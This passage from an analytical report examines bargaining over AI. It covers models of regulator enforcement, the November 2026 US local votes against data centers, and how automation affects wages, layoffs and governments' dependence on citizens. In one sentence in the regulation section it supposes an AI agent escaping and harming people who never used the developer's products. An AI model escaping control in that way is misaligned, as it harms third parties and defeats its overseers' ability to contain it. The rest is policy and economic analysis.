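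Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation in AI, with occasional cooperation between allies, because governments now treat AI as a matter of national security. Fragmentation seems likely for chips and data, but less so for safety testing. A developer can label AI-generated images in Europe alone, but it can't easily train a model to be safe only there. California and the EU already ask for similar risk assessments and incident reports. Lancieri and colleagues thought broad harmonization would need a growing consensus that AI threatens humanity. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2026 that she would bring leading AI developers together to discuss pacing, but the US government still prefers voluntary commitments. The game Lancieri and colleagues use has no numerical payoffs, so it can explain each of the four results more easily than it can predict which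 will occur.

### Can users and journalists make regulators enforce?

The games so far assume that regulators want to enforce their rules. In evolutionary models, regulators choose whether to enforce them. These models follow large groups of players who copy whichever strategy has recently done well, so no player has to calculate an equilibrium.

In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues modeled users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to do their job properly. In the model, good regulation spread when governments rewarded effective regulators, as long as the system wasn't too risky for users. It also spread when users trusted AI only if its regulators were effective, as long as regulation wasn't too expensive.

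Suppose a regulator gains 10 if everyone adopts AI, and proportionally less if fewer people do, while enforcement reduces its payoff by 4. If users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, it is better off by 4 if it doesn't enforce the rules. If some users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record, enforcement is worthwhile once they make up more than 40 percent of users. But checking the record takes effort, and users have less reason to do it when regulators are reliable. Regulators can then become careless again.

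Journalists could do the checking for everyone. In Balabanova and colleagues' model, news reports can also give regulators a reason to enforce the rules, as long as investigating is worthwhile for journalists.

These models treat the public as users who can refuse a product and who know, or can learn, whether the regulator is effective. An employee whose company requires an AI tool can't easily refuse it. The people and organizations harmed by an escaped agent may never have used the developer's products, so their distrust wouldn't reduce the developer's sales. They would have to vote or sue instead. The idea that regulators copy more successful ones also fits the EU's many national authorities better than the AI Office, which alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

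The Act has strengthened the Commission's bargaining position with AI developers, because it can now demand information that they used to provide voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position than before August, though the research exemption gives them a serious defense. Companies covered by the postponed rules have more time to comply, and the people those rules were meant to protect must wait longer. Europeans may be safer if enforcement works, but they may also get some products later. The Commission's powers and requests are well documented, but it is too early to tell whether those powers deter anyone, because the Commission hasn't yet fined a developer under these rules and no court has decided whether the rules cover testing.

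## Local votes on data centers in the United States

An AI company can withhold a model from Europe, but it still needs data centers somewhere to run the model, and American towns can often refuse to host them. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers and sided against the industry in 40.

### What voters decided

Ohio held 21 of the 41 ballot votes covered in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77 percent of voters overall opposed data centers. In several Ohio towns, the restrictions passed with more than 70 percent of the vote.

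Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. The first two columns are based on Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

| Type of measure | Number approved | Room left for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | None, unless the town repeals the ban |
| Partial ban | 12 | Smaller projects or narrow exceptions |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Any deal, but only later |
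| Required vote on large projects | 2 | Any deal that voters approve |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Projects on suitably zoned land |
| Financial guarantees | 1 | Any deal that includes the guarantees |
| Non-binding opposition | 2 | Any deal |

Voters also defeated 13 measures that favored data centers. Seven of these were non-binding, but four would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio, for industrial use. The categories are rough. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three.

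Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use, noise and air pollution. Mahoney adds an older complaint, that polluting industries tend to build in communities of color without giving residents a say. Developers and their supporters pointed to jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Voters there rejected, by 325 to 105, a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the rule would not have affected the data center already under construction. The mayor argued that the rule would burden other businesses and cost too much for a small city. Supporters of the rule blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents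 challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Harwood would have welcomed a second data center.

### Why local consent has a price

Residents have almost no say in how a company designs its models, which it can change from any office without a local permit. They have more power over data centers. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* lists what a site needs: power, land, permits, transmission lines, workers and community support. Few places have all of these, so a town that has them and can withhold a permit can seek payment for its approval.

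A developer can seek a community's support through a community benefit agreement, a contract that promises benefits such as money, local hiring or limits on noise. The money may not reach the people harmed by the data center. Because the whole town shares the tax revenue but only the neighbors hear the cooling fans, a majority can approve a deal that leaves those neighbors worse off.

The veto is worth most before construction starts. After that, the developer can't move the building and is exposed to hold-up if the town raises its demands, so it will want the terms settled in advance. Residents need to find out early enough to object. In Harwood, they learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, according to the resident who led the campaign for the measure. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that the mayor had signed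 a nondisclosure agreement with the developer two months earlier. The developer replied that it holds more public meetings than the law requires.

### One developer and two towns

Suppose a developer can build a data center in town A, where it would be worth 100, or in town B, where a weaker grid connection makes it worth 80. The developer could also build abroad, where it would be worth 40. Either town would suffer harm of 20 from hosting the data center.

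At first, both councils want the project. B would accept as little as 20, which would leave the developer with 60, so the developer will pay A no more than 40. A won't take less than 20. If A and the developer agree on the midpoint, A gets 30. The table shows how this changes when voters ban the project or set a minimum payment that the council can't reduce.

| Restriction | Site | Payment | Developer keeps | A's gain | B's gain |
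|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 30 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| A demands at least 38 | A | 38 | 62 | 18 | 0 |
| A demands at least 50 | B | 25 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| A bans the project | B | 30 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Both demand at least 50 | A | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

Town A's minimum of 38 gets it better terms because the developer does slightly better there than in Town B. A minimum of 50 is more than A's advantage is worth, so the project goes to B. A ban in A helps B even more, because B no longer has to compete with A. If both towns hold out for 50, neither undercuts the other and A gets the full amount, just as workers do better when they refuse a shift together. The towns can then raise their minimum to 60 at most, because above that the developer would build abroad.

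This assumes that A's voters would turn down 37, even though it would leave the town 17 better off than no project. A required vote doesn't guarantee that they would, and a developer may bet that they will accept any decent offer once it is the only one on the ballot. Voters are more likely to refuse if they expect more harm than the council does, or if the offer seems unfair. A law that sets the terms itself is clearer. In Perry, Ohio, developers who want certain tax incentives for very large data centers must now give the community financial guarantees, so officials can't quietly drop those guarantees in the negotiations.

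### Officials who need the voters' approval

A council whose voters must approve a deal can tell a developer that it would like to accept less but can't. This is Schelling's point that negotiators can gain from being unable to concede. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam called such negotiations two-level games. Officials bargain with the other side at one level and need their constituents' approval at the other. Their "win-set" is the set of agreements their constituents would accept. Officials with a small win-set can get better terms, but if it contains nothing the other side would agree to, there is no deal. In the example, a deal between 38 and 40 is possible if the voters' minimum is 38, but no deal is possible if it is 50.

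The village of Ashville, Ohio, wrote a summary of terms to guide its negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX, and voters rejected it on November 3. Village officials can now credibly ask for more, but neither they nor the company can tell from the vote whether residents would approve better terms or don't want the project at all.

Officials may have to worry about voters even when a project doesn't require a vote. In Piqua, Ohio, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data center. In North Carolina, a man who had warned his county commissioners, "We will primary you," later unseated a four-term member, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026).

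Officials sometimes prevent a referendum that residents want. Residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned for a referendum on a data center ordinance they considered too weak. The council repealed the ordinance instead of holding the vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* quotes the mayor as saying that the council could "re-enact it at the next meeting". In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't force a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. A developer that expects a referendum to be blocked in either way has little reason to improve its offer.

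### What bans, moratoria and required votes allow

A ban is the firmest of these commitments and the least useful for bargaining. In June, residents of Monterey Park, California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 for a ban that only voters can lift, as Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports. Developers therefore can't pressure the council into allowing a data center, but the council can't get anything in return for allowing one either. Even a company with a very generous offer would have to win another election first. The ban suits residents who don't want a data center on any terms, but those who wanted better terms have given up the chance to negotiate them.

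A moratorium postpones the bargaining and gives the town time to study how a data center would affect its water and power, and to write rules. This helps if the developer knows far more than the council does. How much pressure the delay puts on the developer depends on what other sites it could use. If each month of delay costs the developer $50 million, it will wait six months only for a site that is worth at least $300 million more than one it could use now. Otherwise it will build elsewhere, and the town will lose the project it was writing rules for.

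Required votes leave the most room for a deal while still limiting what officials can agree to. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. Developers could keep some projects just under these limits, but not the largest AI data centers, which use hundreds or thousands of megawatts.

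A requirement for a public vote can also come too late to affect the project that prompted it. Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle in August 2025, according to Ballotpedia News. In response, 66 percent of voters backed a measure requiring voter approval for future tax districts worth $10 million or more.

### Competition from other towns, states and countries

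Some towns still want data centers. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a project there, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). The plan includes payments to the community in place of taxes. The vote is limited evidence of consent because the company had already started building. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) also notes that the vote was on the financing and didn't directly decide whether the center would be built. Still, the result shows that opposition isn't universal, which matters because a developer needs only one willing town with enough electricity.

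States can change the game more than towns can, because American towns get their zoning powers from their states. A legislature that wants data centers can usually overrule a local ban, but for now several states seem more likely to add restrictions. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Her defeated opponent, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing data center permits. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want a pause. A statewide rule works like the last row of the example, because towns within the state can't undercut each other. It also blocks projects in towns that want them.

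Developers can still leave the state or the country. The remote-access rule on chips makes it easier for American cloud companies than for local ones to expand in places such as Malaysia. But a developer that moved abroad would need permits from another government, which could demand something in return.

### Do the votes affect AI itself?

None of the approved measures covers how a company trains or tests a model. If a project moves from Ohio to Arkansas, the same model runs there. Local votes could affect AI development only by making computing power scarcer or more expensive, or by changing what politicians and companies are willing to do.

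Local restrictions on data centers could slow AI development if they spread. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. If restrictions there delayed half of the projects by a year, somewhat under a quarter of the planned capacity would arrive a year late. This would slow every developer that was short of chips, including the careful ones. It would not bring the inspections or safety research that make a slowdown useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

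Companies have made concessions, but mostly before November. In January, Microsoft said it would ask for electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of the new power plants and grid upgrades its data centers need. OpenAI made a similar pledge. Microsoft presented its promise as a response to political and community opposition, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Some of these arrangements are specific enough to check, such as a Michigan project that will pay for its own battery storage, described in OpenAI's *Stargate Community*.

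Two days after the vote, OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* announced a "National Community Compact" with commitments to the places where it builds. The vote may not have prompted these pledges, since OpenAI said it had been preparing them beforehand, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*. Axios independently supports this account, having described the company's plans for a post-election campaign on November 1, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI може перейменувати свої центри обробки даних на «кампуси обчислень штучного інтелекту»*. Сизов also reports that the data center debate had led Amazon and Microsoft to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments. That change may matter more than the pledges, because residents can't bargain over a project they don't know about.

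OpenAI also wants people to call data centers "compute campuses". Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, treats this as part of the company's effort to win over opponents. In Putnam's terms, OpenAI is trying to enlarge the voters' win-set, the range of deals they would accept, without paying more. A company can break a pledge with little consequence unless a town writes it into a contract with penalties, so towns have good reason to ask for a community benefit agreement while the permit is still pending.

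Data centers have also become an issue in national politics. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. OpenAI evidently expects the subject to stay important, since it planned a campaign to promote both "speed limits" for AI and its new name for data centers. Still, Ruddock, who sympathizes with the opponents, concedes that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. Voters angry about their electricity bills may also lose interest in how AI models behave if electricity becomes cheaper.

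The votes have strengthened residents' bargaining position where a site is hard to replace and no company has started building. They have also helped towns that still want data centers and now face fewer competitors. Developers looking for sites are worse off, while those with finished data centers may gain if computing power becomes scarcer. The election results are solid evidence of opposition, but nobody has yet shown that a town got better terms because of a vote on November 3. So far, there is little evidence of any effect on AI policy itself beyond campaign promises and company announcements.

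## Automation and the bargaining power of workers

Much of the public's bargaining power comes from work, although residents can refuse a data center whether or not they have a job. Employers need people's labor, so workers can ask for higher pay and threaten to strike. Governments need people to pay taxes, run public services and serve in armies, so they have a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. AI may weaken people's bargaining power with both employers and governments, and it can lower wages before it replaces any workers.

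### How a cheaper substitute lowers wages

Suppose each worker at a firm produces $2,000 worth of output a week. Without the job, a worker gets $400 a week, from strike pay during a dispute or from benefits afterwards. The firm could have software do the same work for $1,800 a week per worker, so it would keep $200 per worker each week during a strike. Agreement adds $1,400 to what the worker and the firm would get in total without it. With equal bargaining weights they split that gain equally, so the wage is $1,100. If the software's price falls to $1,200, the firm keeps $800 during a strike and the wage falls to $800. The firm still employs everyone, because workers cost less than the software.

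This assumes that the firm can switch the software on as soon as a strike begins. If it can use the software only by permanently replacing its workers, the two sides agree on $1,200 until the software costs less than $1,200.

| Weekly cost of software | Wage if software can run during a strike | Wage if it can only replace workers for good |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | $1,100 | $1,200 |
| $1,200 | $800 | $1,200 |
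| $800 | $600 | $800 |

AI can also raise wages by making workers more productive. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), which models collective bargaining as a Nash bargain between a firm and all its workers, finds that technology can raise or lower workers' power. Suppose the software costs $1,200 and can run during a strike, but a worker who uses it as a tool produces $2,600 a week. The wage is then $1,100 again instead of $800, but the worker gets 42 percent of the output, compared with 55 percent when the wage was previously $1,100.

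Workers can lose bargaining power and still earn as much or more. Workers' share of US income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, before the current AI boom. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would reduce this share further but raise average wages, though wages could fall in some sectors. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation raises wages if AI complements labor and lowers them if AI is a perfect substitute for it.

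### Why firms may automate too much

Workers are also customers, so layoffs can reduce firms' sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) asks whether firms would stop automating if they all saw this happening. In the paper's model, several identical firms each decide how many tasks to give to AI. A firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but shares the lost sales with its rivals.

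For example, suppose a task costs $100 if a worker does it and $60 if AI does. Workers who lose their jobs recover a quarter of their pay through new jobs or benefits. They lose the other $75, and would have spent 80 percent of it on this industry's products. Each automated task saves the firm that automates it $40 but costs the industry $60 in sales. If the industry has two firms, each loses $30 of those sales. The table shows a firm's own gain or loss per task.

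| | Rival keeps its workers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep workers | 0 | -30 |
| Automate | 10 | -20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms automate and lose $20 per task, though they would lose nothing if both kept their workers. A monopolist would lose the whole $60 in sales, so it wouldn't automate. With ten firms, one that automated alone would lose only $6 in sales and gain $34 overall, so competition makes the problem worse.

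In the full model, each additional task is harder to automate, so firms automate some of their tasks but not all. One of the paper's examples has seven firms, AI that costs 30 percent of the wage, displaced workers who recover 30 percent of their pay, and workers who spend half their income in the industry. Each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, but profits would be highest if they all stopped at 35 percent, and workers would be better off too.

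### Why bargaining does not stop it

A union could demand severance pay for each job that AI replaces. If severance were 20 percent of the wage in the seven-firm example, each firm would automate 46 percent of its tasks instead of 65. The rate that maximizes the firms' joint profit would also fall, to 25 percent, so they would still automate too much. Severance would stop the excess automation only if it replaced all of a worker's lost income. In this example, the lost income is 70 percent of the wage, which is everything a firm saves by automating a task, so no firm would want to agree to it. The union also has no reason to bargain over the sales that other firms lose, because that loss falls on those firms' owners, who aren't in the negotiation.

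The firms could instead agree among themselves to stop at 35 percent. But a firm that secretly went back to 65 percent would gain 4.5 percent of its original wage bill. If all seven did so, each would lose that much compared with keeping the pact. If only four firms joined the pact, they would still automate 50 percent, because they would ignore the sales lost by the other three.

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sometimes sustain a slowdown because each prefers to slow down if its rival does. Here, however, each firm prefers to automate regardless of what the others do, so talking doesn't help. Firms would also find it hard to punish a rival for breaking an agreement, since they can't easily see how much it has automated or undo their own investments. Such an agreement could violate antitrust law as well.

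### What a tax on automation would do

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. The tax should equal the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates the task. In their seven-firm example, the tax is 30 percent of the wage and reduces automation to 35 percent.

Other policies do much less because they hardly change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A basic income paid to everyone gives firms more customers whether or not they automate, so they still automate 65 percent of tasks. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of every firm's earnings, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers half of all profits would lower automation only to 64 percent. Retraining helps more because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. The government could pay for retraining with the automation tax, then lower the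 tax as more workers found jobs.

A tax on automation would be hard to administer. Officials would need to decide what counts as an automated task, which is difficult when a firm hires fewer people after buying software. If only one country taxed automation, the tax might also drive automation abroad.

### How much the model depends on its assumptions

The result depends most on what happens to people who lose their jobs. If they recovered all their income, firms would automate the right amount. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because each would share the benefit of the extra spending with its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

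The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half there, firms in the example would automate 61 percent instead of 65, so this assumption alone makes little difference. But the model has only one industry and treats money spent elsewhere as lost. In a whole economy, profits spent on a new data center become income for the people who build it. The paper argues that including other industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all of them. That is true only if the owners' spending and investment don't make up for the lost wages.

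Falling wages reduce the savings from automation, so they may stop firms from automating. But if wages have to fall nearly to the cost of AI first, workers will have little to spend. Lower prices are a better reason for optimism because they let people buy more with the same income, but the model mostly leaves them out.

There is little evidence yet that the trap exists. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. But a company may prefer that explanation to admitting it had hired too many people. Falling profits across an industry after mass layoffs would be better evidence, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say this pattern hasn't appeared. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that forecasts of job losses differ widely because they depend on how fast AI improves, how quickly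 firms adopt it and how well workers adapt.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Workers who lose power over their employers may still get help from the government. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites shared political power mainly because they feared revolution. Offering the poor money instead would have created a commitment problem, because the elites would have had no reason to keep paying once the unrest had passed. The vote let poorer people set taxes themselves in later years.

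Suppose a revolution would bring the poor 5 a year, while the elite could pay them 10 in any year when they threaten one. Over ten years, the revolution is worth 50. If the poor can threaten to revolt in only one year in ten, they can expect 10 now and an average of 1 a year afterwards, or 19 in total, so they will revolt unless they get something more lasting, such as the vote. If they can threaten to revolt in eight years out of ten, they can expect 82, so they will accept the payments without the vote.

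People who can threaten revolution only occasionally can therefore win more rights than people who always can. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, introduced a welfare state before it became a full democracy. In Britain, major riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867. Prime Minister Earl Grey said in 1831 that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

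Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of the research, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Rulers also needed soldiers, and most European laws on universal suffrage passed around the time of major wars. Employers needed educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to people in power. AI could weaken all of these motives if drones replace soldiers, software replaces skilled workers and surveillance makes revolts easier to stop.

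### Would governments still need the public?

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Laine, compares a future state that relies on AI revenue with states that rely on oil. A government that taxes wages earns more when its people are healthy and educated, while one that gets its money from oil wells or data centers can keep its revenue without spending on schools. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. A large rise in the share from corporate taxes would be an early sign that governments were becoming less dependent on workers.

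*Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and concludes that governments should pass the tax before they lose interest in their citizens' needs. This is another example of Fearon's commitment problem, since the public is growing weaker and should ask now for something that will be hard to take away later.

Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still at 109 per 1,000. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes the generous welfare systems in Oman and most Gulf monarchies to threats of revolt, but they doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI. Norway,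 by contrast, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

### Votes, courts and ownership

The main objection to Drago and Laine's argument is that people have power for reasons other than their work, and Norway's experience supports this objection. Retired people vote, and politicians compete for their support even though few retirees have jobs. Courts also enforce the rights of people who earn nothing. In the Four Societal Actors framework, voting and lawsuits are separate checks from strikes, so people can lose one without losing the others.

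Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also supports this objection, because the vote is valuable to the poor precisely when they can no longer threaten anyone. But the model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. A government that no longer needed workers or soldiers would have less to lose by ignoring a court or postponing an election. Von Knebel cites a study in which only a fifth of democracies that began to turn autocratic avoided a breakdown. Established democracies have some protection, but the history of oil states can't show how well it would hold if AI could also do the work of police and officials.

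Owning assets gives people an income without work, but most people own very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies.

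### Which policies improve the public's fallback

The next table returns to the wage example, with software that costs $800 a week and can run during a strike.

| Policy | Wage | Total income with the job | Income without the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | $600 | $400 |
| $200 a week for people who aren't working, including strikers | $700 | $700 | $600 |
| $200 a week for everyone | $600 | $800 | $600 |
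| $200 weekly tax on software that replaces a worker | $700 | $700 | $400 |
| Contract that bars the firm from replacing workers with software | $1,200 | $1,200 | $400 |

**Income support** raises the wage in this example only if people lose it when they work. A basic income goes to strikers and employees alike, so it doesn't change what they gain by reaching a deal. It could still help strikers hold out longer, because they would be less desperate for the next paycheck. But a basic income might not replace everything people lose with a job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in four countries and found that a fifth of workers would keep their jobs even if offered 120 percent of their salary to leave.

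**Shares in AI capital** would work like the payment to everyone, but would pay more as AI profits grew. One version is universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake in companies or a public fund. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses it alongside "social automation funds". Growiec and colleagues argue that if AI could do all essential work, nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. Only policies that shared this income could then reduce inequality for long. A basic income would qualify if taxes on capital paid for it and it grew with capital income. A later government might find individual shares harder to take away than a yearly payment, but poor people might sell their shares early. A country whose AI belonged to foreign companies would have less income to share.

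Collective bargaining over automation has the largest effect on wages in the example because it prevents the employer from replacing workers with software. But it doesn't help people without a contract, and it may lead the firm to hire fewer people or lose business to rivals that use AI. Workers also have to keep the protection in the next negotiation, when the software may be cheaper.

**A tax on automation** makes it more expensive for an employer to replace workers with software, so workers can bargain for better terms. They gain even if the firm never buys the software and so never pays the tax. People without jobs benefit only if the tax raises money and the government spends it on them.

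### What unions are winning now

Some recent contracts limit how employers can use AI. In October 2026, seven workers at a Washington bookstore approved a three-year contract that lets AI "enhance" their work but not replace them, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. Phillips reports in *News Guild of Maine Ratifies Historic, Expanded Contract* that in November, a union at a group of Maine newspapers won AI protections and raises of at least $5,000 by the end of 2028 for nearly 200 workers.

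Reuters journalists voted overwhelmingly in November to authorize a strike after a year of negotiations. In December they reached a tentative deal with a 12 percent raise and limits on AI (Lindsay 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*). The timing suggests the threat to strike still gave them bargaining power in a business where AI can write text, but the company may have been willing to settle without it.

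Instead of seeking a ban on AI, unions can also ask for a say in how employers use it. The health care company Kaiser Permanente agreed with a group of unions to include workers in its decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that stronger bargaining rights would encourage companies to choose AI that complements workers' skills. Such AI would resemble the software in the earlier example, in which a worker using it produced $2,600 a week.

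These contracts are a poor guide to workers in general, because unions announce the deals they win and most don't publicize the clauses they gave up. The contracts also can't show what wages would have been without AI. Jacobs's survey suggests that fear of AI may weaken workers' demands before any layoffs. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept a smaller guaranteed income to leave it. But pessimistic people might both expect automation and ask for less, so this doesn't prove that fear weakened their demands.

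Contract clauses on AI have so far strengthened a few groups of union members against their employers, but workers without a union have gained little from them. Employers gain bargaining power wherever software could keep a business running during a strike. The wage argument follows from standard bargaining theory, but nobody has measured how much AI has lowered negotiated wages. The layoff model explains how a trap could arise but is not evidence that one has. The claim that governments will stop serving the public is the least certain, because it depends on a degree of automation that no country has reached.
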